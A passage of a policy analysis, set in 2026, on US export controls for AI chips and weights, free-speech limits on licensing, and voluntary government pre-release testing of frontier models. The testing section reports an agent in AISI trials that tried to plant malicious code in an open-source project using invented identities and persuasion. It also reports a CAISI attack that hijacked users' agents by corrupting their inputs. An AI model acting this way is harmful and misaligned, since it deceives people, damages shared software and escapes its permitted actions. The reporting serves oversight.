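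Legion could have answered that a defendant cannot usually end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement on Anthropic. But a customer with working access has little reason to pay lawyers to establish a principle, and Anthropic, which had more at stake, had settled.

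### Remote use of chips under the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule that BIS published in November 2026 controls hardware, which avoids the legal question of whether remote use counts as an export. Moving a chip to another country is clearly an export, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use the goods.

Morrison Foerster explains that, under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies to later transfers and changes of use, so a data center that bought its chips for local customers may need a license before it takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centers that already serve such companies have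 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, added up across linked data centers, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model on the chips they rent.

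The requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so the agency may not regard the rule as entirely new.

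### What BIS can do without a new statute

BIS has ample power over the weights of a closed model. It could publish another entry like ECCN 4E091, with immediate effect. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker route, the temporary category 0Y521, which covers items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used that category in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to analyze satellite images. BIS can also send a single developer an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for specific transfers of the weights, and it can require licenses for foreign employees who work with them.

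BIS can also control some remote access if the model runs abroad. If it requires a license to copy a model to a data center in Ireland, it can grant the license on the condition that the developer doesn't serve Chinese military suppliers from that data center. BIS doesn't need to treat each prompt as an export, because the model file itself has crossed a border. A developer could avoid the condition by serving the same customers from Virginia, though the connection would be slightly slower.

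For models on American servers, BIS's most solid power is its control over services that Americans provide, which it mentioned in 2009. The current version of that rule covers support for weapons programs and for military intelligence in listed countries, but not services to foreign customers in general. BIS can also notify a company that a particular activity needs a license. If officials thought that a customer of Anthropic was working for Chinese military intelligence, they could have used this rule to make Anthropic cut the customer off, wherever the server was.

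The Treasury Department has clearer authority over services, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and Legion claimed that exemption for Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay also finds no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter in the sanctions rules.

A general ban on foreigners using a model in the United States would therefore need either a new statute or a court willing to accept a reading that BIS rejected for years. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), dated August 3, five senators asked six senior officials whether the administration would again use export controls to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the country, and on what legal basis. Until someone settles the question, the next developer to receive a letter imposing such a restriction will have to decide within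 hours whether to rely on BIS's older reading, and its executives could face prosecution if a court later rejects that reading.

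## Published weights and free speech as limits on licensing

A developer can avoid export licensing, and any dispute over what counts as an "export", by publishing its model's weights. The export regulations treat unclassified material as published if people can get it, without restrictions on further distribution, through an open website, a subscription available to anyone, a public library or a conference open to the interested public. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign editor without a license if the author intends it to become public once the editor accepts it. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it applies whichever way a court would classify a file of weights.

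The words "without restrictions" leave some cases unclear. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers it selected from those who applied, so the weights did not yet count as published. Within about a week somebody leaked them online, where anyone could download them. The regulations do not say that the owner must have agreed to publication, so a person who then copied the file to a server abroad could have argued that no export rule applied. If a company downloads published weights and trains them further in private, the new weights are unpublished and the regulations apply to them.

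Universities benefit from a related exclusion for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A foreign doctoral student at a US university can help train a model that the university intends to publish, even before the weights are public, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication.

The exclusion can produce perverse results. In June 2026 Anthropic needed a license before a single French bank could use Mythos 5. If it had posted the weights for anyone to download, including Russian military intelligence, it could have argued that it needed no license. BIS used to tell scientists they could send a paper to a foreign journal without a license because publication would make the contents public. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to try this, and BIS could have answered that the weights were still unpublished at the moment of upload and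 therefore still subject to its rules.

Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can undo, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can then remove the model's safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

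The exclusion is part of BIS's own regulations, so BIS could narrow it, as it did in 2020 for files that a machine can use to make a gun. According to Just Security, doing this for open models would require developers to check who each user was, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The exemption from the 2026 review

The White House drew a similar line in the voluntary review it set up under Executive Order 14409. The dispute behind it began on July 16, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that impressed even skeptics (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones (MacCarthy, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026).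 Nvidia responded with an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so a few days later, while Anthropic, which has released no open-weight model, did not sign (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Techdirt, 2026). Washington then dropped the idea of a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

On August 4 the White House went over the review framework with staff from leading AI companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that it would cover closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and that an open model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply. Outsiders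 cannot check these reports against the framework's text, which was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers as unknown. Open-source developers largely missed the August preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), so many of those who benefit from the exemption know of it only from the press.

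MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake, and the article's best example is Meta. Because a testing company had set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during the test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt the new model from the same testing. One could also argue that the plan is a reason to test it more, because Meta can correct or withdraw a closed model but not an open one.

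Defenders of the exemption often say that testing safeguards is pointless when a user can strip them out, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and cut the user off. A better reply is that testers can measure what a model does with its safeguards removed, which is what anyone deciding whether to publish it needs to know.

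A more practical defense of not reviewing open models is that, if they trail closed ones, government testers will already have seen any dangerous ability in a closed model by the time an open one acquires it. This argument holds only while open models stay behind, which may be why officials reportedly kept the option of reviewing an open model that catches up.

### How far behind open models are

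Recent estimates mostly put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares an open model with the first public closed model to score as high on a general index of benchmarks. Epoch AI uses its own index, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines the gap in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

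| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General benchmarks | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General benchmarks | The leading ones since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | The leading ones | 4.4 months |
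| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag measured in Raschka's way drops when a new open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was 130, so the lag in general ability shows no clear trend. On hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range, which suggests that the narrowing may not have lasted.

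On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models' lag of 4.4 months means that the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). American government testers at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open model at its release, but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons all leave out models that the labs have not released, whose weights may be the most valuable to a thief.

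### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot keep its lead by denying its models to others. The day after the June order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised customers access without borders. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open models had less than 2 percent of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that customers can find alternatives for ordinary work. They are weaker evidence about dangerous work, since a company that picks a cheap model to summarize its documents doesn't need the model that is best at hacking.

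The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that a short lead helps defenders only if they get the better model first. Suppose a closed model can find a serious flaw in hospital software today. The software's maker needs 60 days to fix it, and hospitals need another 90 to install the fix. If open models will find the same flaw in 180 days, the hospitals finish with a month to spare. If open models need only 93 days, some hospitals are exposed to attackers for 57 days. AISI has given the same warning about a narrowing gap, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

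This is a good reason to keep a model's weights away from attackers, since a stolen copy would eliminate the lead, but it doesn't justify every kind of license. The June order cut off foreign defenders along with foreign attackers, which wasted some of the lead it was meant to protect. A delay is also less useful where nobody can issue a patch. If a model helps people make a pathogen, a few months matter only if someone uses them, for example to tighten the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Just Security takes a similar view of export controls in general, arguing that they may provide time but cannot determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

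### Where export rules can still reach open models

Developers lose control of weights when they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, BIS can use its powers over private weights. Afterwards, it can restrict the chips that people abroad use to run open models or train new ones. It can also still control services that Americans provide, so an engineer who adapts a published model for Chinese military intelligence may need a license for the work, though not for the file.

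MacCarthy wants the government to go further and ban open models that fail a safety assessment. It would enforce the ban against sites such as Hugging Face, where most people download weights, and against the cloud companies that run the models. BIS could not do this under its present regulations, which do not cover published weights. Congress could pass a law, or Commerce could try using its separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

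The usual objection is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that only outlaws would have guns if governments banned them. The comparison has some force for the largest models, because a criminal also needs the hardware to run them. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips. A small gang without a cloud computing account would struggle to run it. But many smaller models fit on one good computer, and a hostile government has its own data centers.

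### The encryption cases

A rule against publishing or downloading weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department required a license for both and refused to grant one. Bernstein sued and won, and in 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though a computer could run it. The majority said its decision did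 not cover object code, the compiled form.

The court then examined the license process, which Commerce had taken over in 1996. It found that officials could refuse a license on grounds as vague as national security or foreign policy, that the 90-day limit on a decision no longer applied once a case went to the President, and that applicants could not get ordinary court review. Today's export license process still has all three features.

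The ruling is not binding, however, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. Before they could decide, the government gave way and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have still cited the ruling widely, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

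Courts sometimes ruled against programmers. The State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed his challenge. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, between the Bernstein and Junger decisions. People could now post encryption source code online without asking permission first, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped that notice requirement for most published code that uses standard methods. The lawsuits were probably one reason for the change in 2000. Another was that American software companies had complained for years about losing customers to foreign rivals who could sell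 strong encryption freely. Opponents of controls on AI models now make a similar argument.

### Whether weights are speech

One argument for protecting weights is that language models are made of speech. An essay on the legal site Lawfare describes them as models of "pure speech", which would mean that the government needs a compelling reason to restrict them and must use the narrowest means that works. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on the outputs instead, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and that a developer who selects training data and sets guardrails is making editorial choices of the kind the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing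 and using open models.

The right to receive ideas matters most for a ban on foreign models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could cite that case without claiming that Moonshot has constitutional rights.

Rozenshtein argues that weights are a functional object, a list of numbers that people use to make a computer do something. Anyone who knows a little Python can read a small model's source code, but even an expert looking at its weights sees only numbers. People can learn about a model by studying its weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech, because the same reasoning would make padlocks speech. The example comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, who notes that the best way to explain a new padlock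 may be to hand someone the lock. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a training process produces the weights, so no human writes them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise expects the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The fact that people cannot read model weights is not enough to deny them free speech protection. Nobody can read a music file by eye either, yet the government could not require a license for songs. A better reason to treat weights differently is that they carry no particular message, unlike a music file, which carries a song that somebody wrote. Weights can produce a sonnet, a tax form or a computer virus, depending on what the user asks for.

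Rozenshtein accepts that the government could violate users' rights by keeping weights from them, just as it would by banning a video game on the grounds that the game's compiled code is a mere machine. The answer in 2024 was that most people used closed models or the cloud and did not need the weights. That answer is weaker now that many people use open models through hosting companies, which need the weights even though their users don't.

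Even if weights count as speech, a court would ask why the government wanted to restrict them. If the reason is what a model does, such as breaking into computers, judges would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and a burden on speech not much greater than that purpose requires. A restriction based on the information a model gives people, such as instructions for a weapon, looks more like a rule about content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test to a ban on giving advice to terrorist groups because the banned act consisted of speaking, but it still upheld the ban. A model that writes and runs an attack by itself would therefore be easier to regulate than one that explains how to carry one out.

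### Three kinds of license

A license requirement for speech is a prior restraint: the state stops the speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are suspicious of this because an official can suppress speech by not answering an application. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and, to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case, with a prompt ruling by a judge. Other decisions require definite standards, so that officials cannot favor people they like. In 2002 the Court relaxed the *Freedman* procedure for permits that don't depend on content, such as those for large events in a city park, but it still expected adequate standards and access to a court.

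A license requirement is easiest to defend when it covers private transfers of weights abroad, because a lab that copies a secret file to its data center in Abu Dhabi is not addressing the public. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge from Chi Mak, an engineer whom a jury had convicted of trying to send restricted naval technology to China. ECCN 4E091 also had a definite standard, the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its weak point would have been limited access to judicial review, although ECRA does not expressly rule out constitutional claims.

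A license to publish weights would be much closer to Bernstein's case. If a court regarded weights as speech, it would probably reject a scheme that used the present export procedure, under which no reply counts as a refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Such a scheme might have a published test and a deadline of a few weeks, after which the developer may publish unless the government persuades a judge to stop the release. These protections would burden the state only modestly, and developers need clear standards and deadlines anyway to plan.

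The government's best argument for licensing publication is that punishing the developer later would not bring the weights back. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a prior restraint only against "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A model that could reliably guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus might meet that standard, but one that finds minor, already known software flaws would not. The Lawfare article on safety laws, which defended a California bill that the governor later vetoed, argued that the state could even use a safety test that no developer can yet pass, but not one it had made impossible on purpose. In June 2026 officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, and a judge might have found it hard to decide whether that demand was deliberately impossible or just beyond what developers could yet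 do.

An is-informed letter has none of the safeguards. The think tank R Street notes that Commerce acted against Anthropic without published criteria or notice. Whether that matters constitutionally depends on what the letter restricts. The letter to Anthropic restricted a commercial service rather than publication, so a challenge would have rested mainly on the rights of the service's users, including the Americans who lost access even though the letter did not name them.

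A letter to a developer about to publish would be a harder case. Suppose Commerce learns on a Friday that an American lab will post a powerful model's weights on Monday, and orders it to get a license first. The government would argue that the weights are still unpublished and that posting them online sends them abroad. The lab would argue that publication takes them outside the regulations and that the order is a prior restraint on a single speaker, not based on any standard. If the lab obeyed and sued, it might get a ruling quickly, since the Pentagon Papers case went from the first court order to a Supreme Court decision in 15 days. If it posted the weights first, the government could prosecute its executives, but other people would already have downloaded the model.

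## Agreements that let governments test models before release

Governments have also tried testing agreements, which are much milder than licenses. A developer lets a government body examine a new model, usually before its public release, and the testers tell the developer what they found. The developer still decides whether and when to release the model.

### What the testers receive

Testers usually access a closed-weight model much as customers do, by sending prompts to the developer's servers, and the weights stay with the developer. Once the developer closes the testers' account, they can no longer use the model or check whether customers get the version they examined.

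The main privilege these agreements give government testers is access to a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help make a nerve agent, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to decline. A version that never refuses shows which is true. The testers can then attack the ordinary version to see how well its safeguards hold. A government needs both results, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

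Developers "frequently" give such versions to CAISI, the testing body within the American standards agency NIST, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both given Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) unpublished tools and details of how their safeguards work.

NIST adds that its agreements support testing in classified environments but does not explain how. Testers could use a secure connection to the developer or run a copy of the model inside a government facility. If they ran a copy, the state would temporarily hold the weights, which is much closer to possession than anything else in these agreements.

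### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two such agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The government would therefore have had no contract to enforce if OpenAI had released a model without showing it to the institute first.

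The Trump administration kept the agreements when the institute became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the new agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies NIST named did not include Meta or Amazon, which also train large models.

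By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many were done before release.

NIST has disclosed the partners and the general form of access, and has said that evaluators from other agencies may take part. Its announcements leave out the terms that would matter most in a dispute: how many days before release the testers get a model, which models count as "major", who may see the results, and what happens if a developer ignores them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

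CAISI itself used to publish some findings. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The instruction apparently did not cover everything, since CAISI later published its assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it could test without an agreement. It has also invited comments until February 2027 on draft NIST guidance for evaluating how far AI increases people's abilities. Outsiders have mainly lost information about the strongest American models.

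The center is small for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By October the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the AP that politics might influence the findings or that officials might soften them to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more money.

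An older reason to doubt the center's independence is that two of its duties can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among them evaluating American models and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If testers found a serious danger in an American model, they would give those governments a reason to regulate it.

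### Britain's access and its interruption

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Companies have always given it access to their models voluntarily. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all giving it their recent core frontier models before release.

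On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out. The previous week, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" (Politico, quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The reported request had no stated legal basis, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

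The US administration reversed its position on British testing in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

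### What some of the tests found

In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The American team gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45 percent), while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent). The testers cautioned that they had limited time and resources. OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks before the results came out, and nothing in them suggested a reason to hold it back.

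In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and act on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released product. OpenAI's engineers first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. CAISI's researchers combined them with a known technique for corrupting the information an agent relies on, and could then take over another user's agent about half the time, CyberScoop reported. The product stayed on sale, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

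From May to August 2025, AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its own monitoring models. The testers could find a weakness, wait for OpenAI to fix it and attack again. This process blurs the line between inspecting a product and helping to build it, but it probably improves safety more than a verdict just before launch.

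Over four days in July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and the companies' hacking filters were switched off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell which was more likely to misbehave in a given run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. It failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

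Ordinary customers do not get a model in that condition, so the rate of about 8 percent is weak evidence about daily use. The results also came too late to affect Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5 in June, and the model's availability did not change after them.

Even a large test can miss rare behavior. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of every thousand. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 122 runs is 1 − 0.999^122, or about 11 percent. If a company's customers start a million such tasks a day, the behavior would occur about a thousand times a day. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations likely to provoke the behavior, as AISI did, but they have to guess which situations those are. More time with the model also helps, and the developer decides how much time they get.

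None of these tests is known to have delayed or stopped a release. The answers to the five questions reflect that.

| Question | Answer for the testing agreements |
|---|---|
| What is covered? | Access to the models that the developer submits; the weights normally stay with the developer |
| Which act needs permission? | None |
| What happens if the state says nothing? | The developer may release the model |
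| Who decides, and by what standard? | The developer decides on release, and no public standard defines a pass |
| What appeal exists? | None, because the testers make no binding decision |

### Whether knowledge is worth having without a veto

Before these agreements, a government knew little about an unreleased model beyond what the developer chose to tell it. Government testers can now run the same tasks on rival companies' models, which no single company can easily do. They also bring different skills from the developers', as the flaws found in ChatGPT Agent showed. Officials who learn early that a model is good at breaking into hospital software can warn hospitals, whether or not they can stop the release.

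The gain from these agreements is real but fragile, because a developer can submit a model late, withhold one it has concerns about, or stop taking part. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she was deeply worried about how fast the technology moved compared with government. An agreement that lets the developer set the schedule does little to close that gap.

Publishing test results could give the testers some influence even without a veto. The AP report compares CAISI with the highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. A carmaker may lose customers over a poor crash rating even if its car is legal, but a developer whose model does badly in a secret test loses nothing unless officials act on the result. CAISI gave up one of its few means of pressure when it stopped publishing results on leading American models.

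Testers have reason to keep some details secret, because a full report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. They can still publish the scores, and the institutes published much of their o1 results without obvious harm.

The American government can use other powers to act on what it learns from testing. Kessler says CAISI was responsible for assessing the risk behind the June 2026 order, so a test with no legal consequences of its own can inform a binding export order. Britain has no such powers over an American company. If AISI finds a danger in a model that runs in Virginia, it depends largely on the developer or the American government to address it.

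This link to other powers can give developers a reason to hand over less, especially the versions without safeguards, which look most dangerous. The reported approval of Fable 5 did not protect Anthropic from the June order, and a bad result might bring an order within hours. But if officials promised never to act on what they found, the developer alone would decide whether to do anything about it. A law could resolve this by requiring access and limiting what the state may do with the findings, while a voluntary agreement has to rely on trust.

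The administration has also turned to private auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31. The auditors might well examine more of a company than CAISI's small staff has time to. But each company hires its own auditors, the pledge is voluntary, and it sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a developer could keep the pledge and still release its next model before the audit is done.

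## When a voluntary review works as a license

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after weeks of infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The resulting program is formally voluntary, like the testing agreements, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. By August, critics on the left and the right were calling it a licensing system anyway.

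### Section 3 and the powers it leaves alone

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. A model whose only dangerous capabilities are in biology would not qualify.

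Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its model's result. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. Under the diffusion rule, by contrast, a developer could check this by counting its own training operations.

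The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that gave the government access on September 1 could supply its partners on October 1 and the public later. The order sets no limit on the partner stage and does not specify what happens if officials still have doubts on the thirtieth day.

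Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The administration gave up little with this concession because, as Just Security notes, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting a new one from Congress.

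Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the words "in this section" rule out a license based on section 3 but not one based on export law. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to impose a license on Anthropic. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose review took three months could not sue over the 30-day limit by relying on the order alone.

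### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company with a powerful model to release. According to Axios, it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before Anthropic shut down its two models. In late June, the White House's National Cyber Director and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

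Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cited a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing it without approval.

OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that Altman had told employees the government was approving it "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, describing the partners as organizations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that OpenAI had sent officials a list. The company added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because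 it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else.

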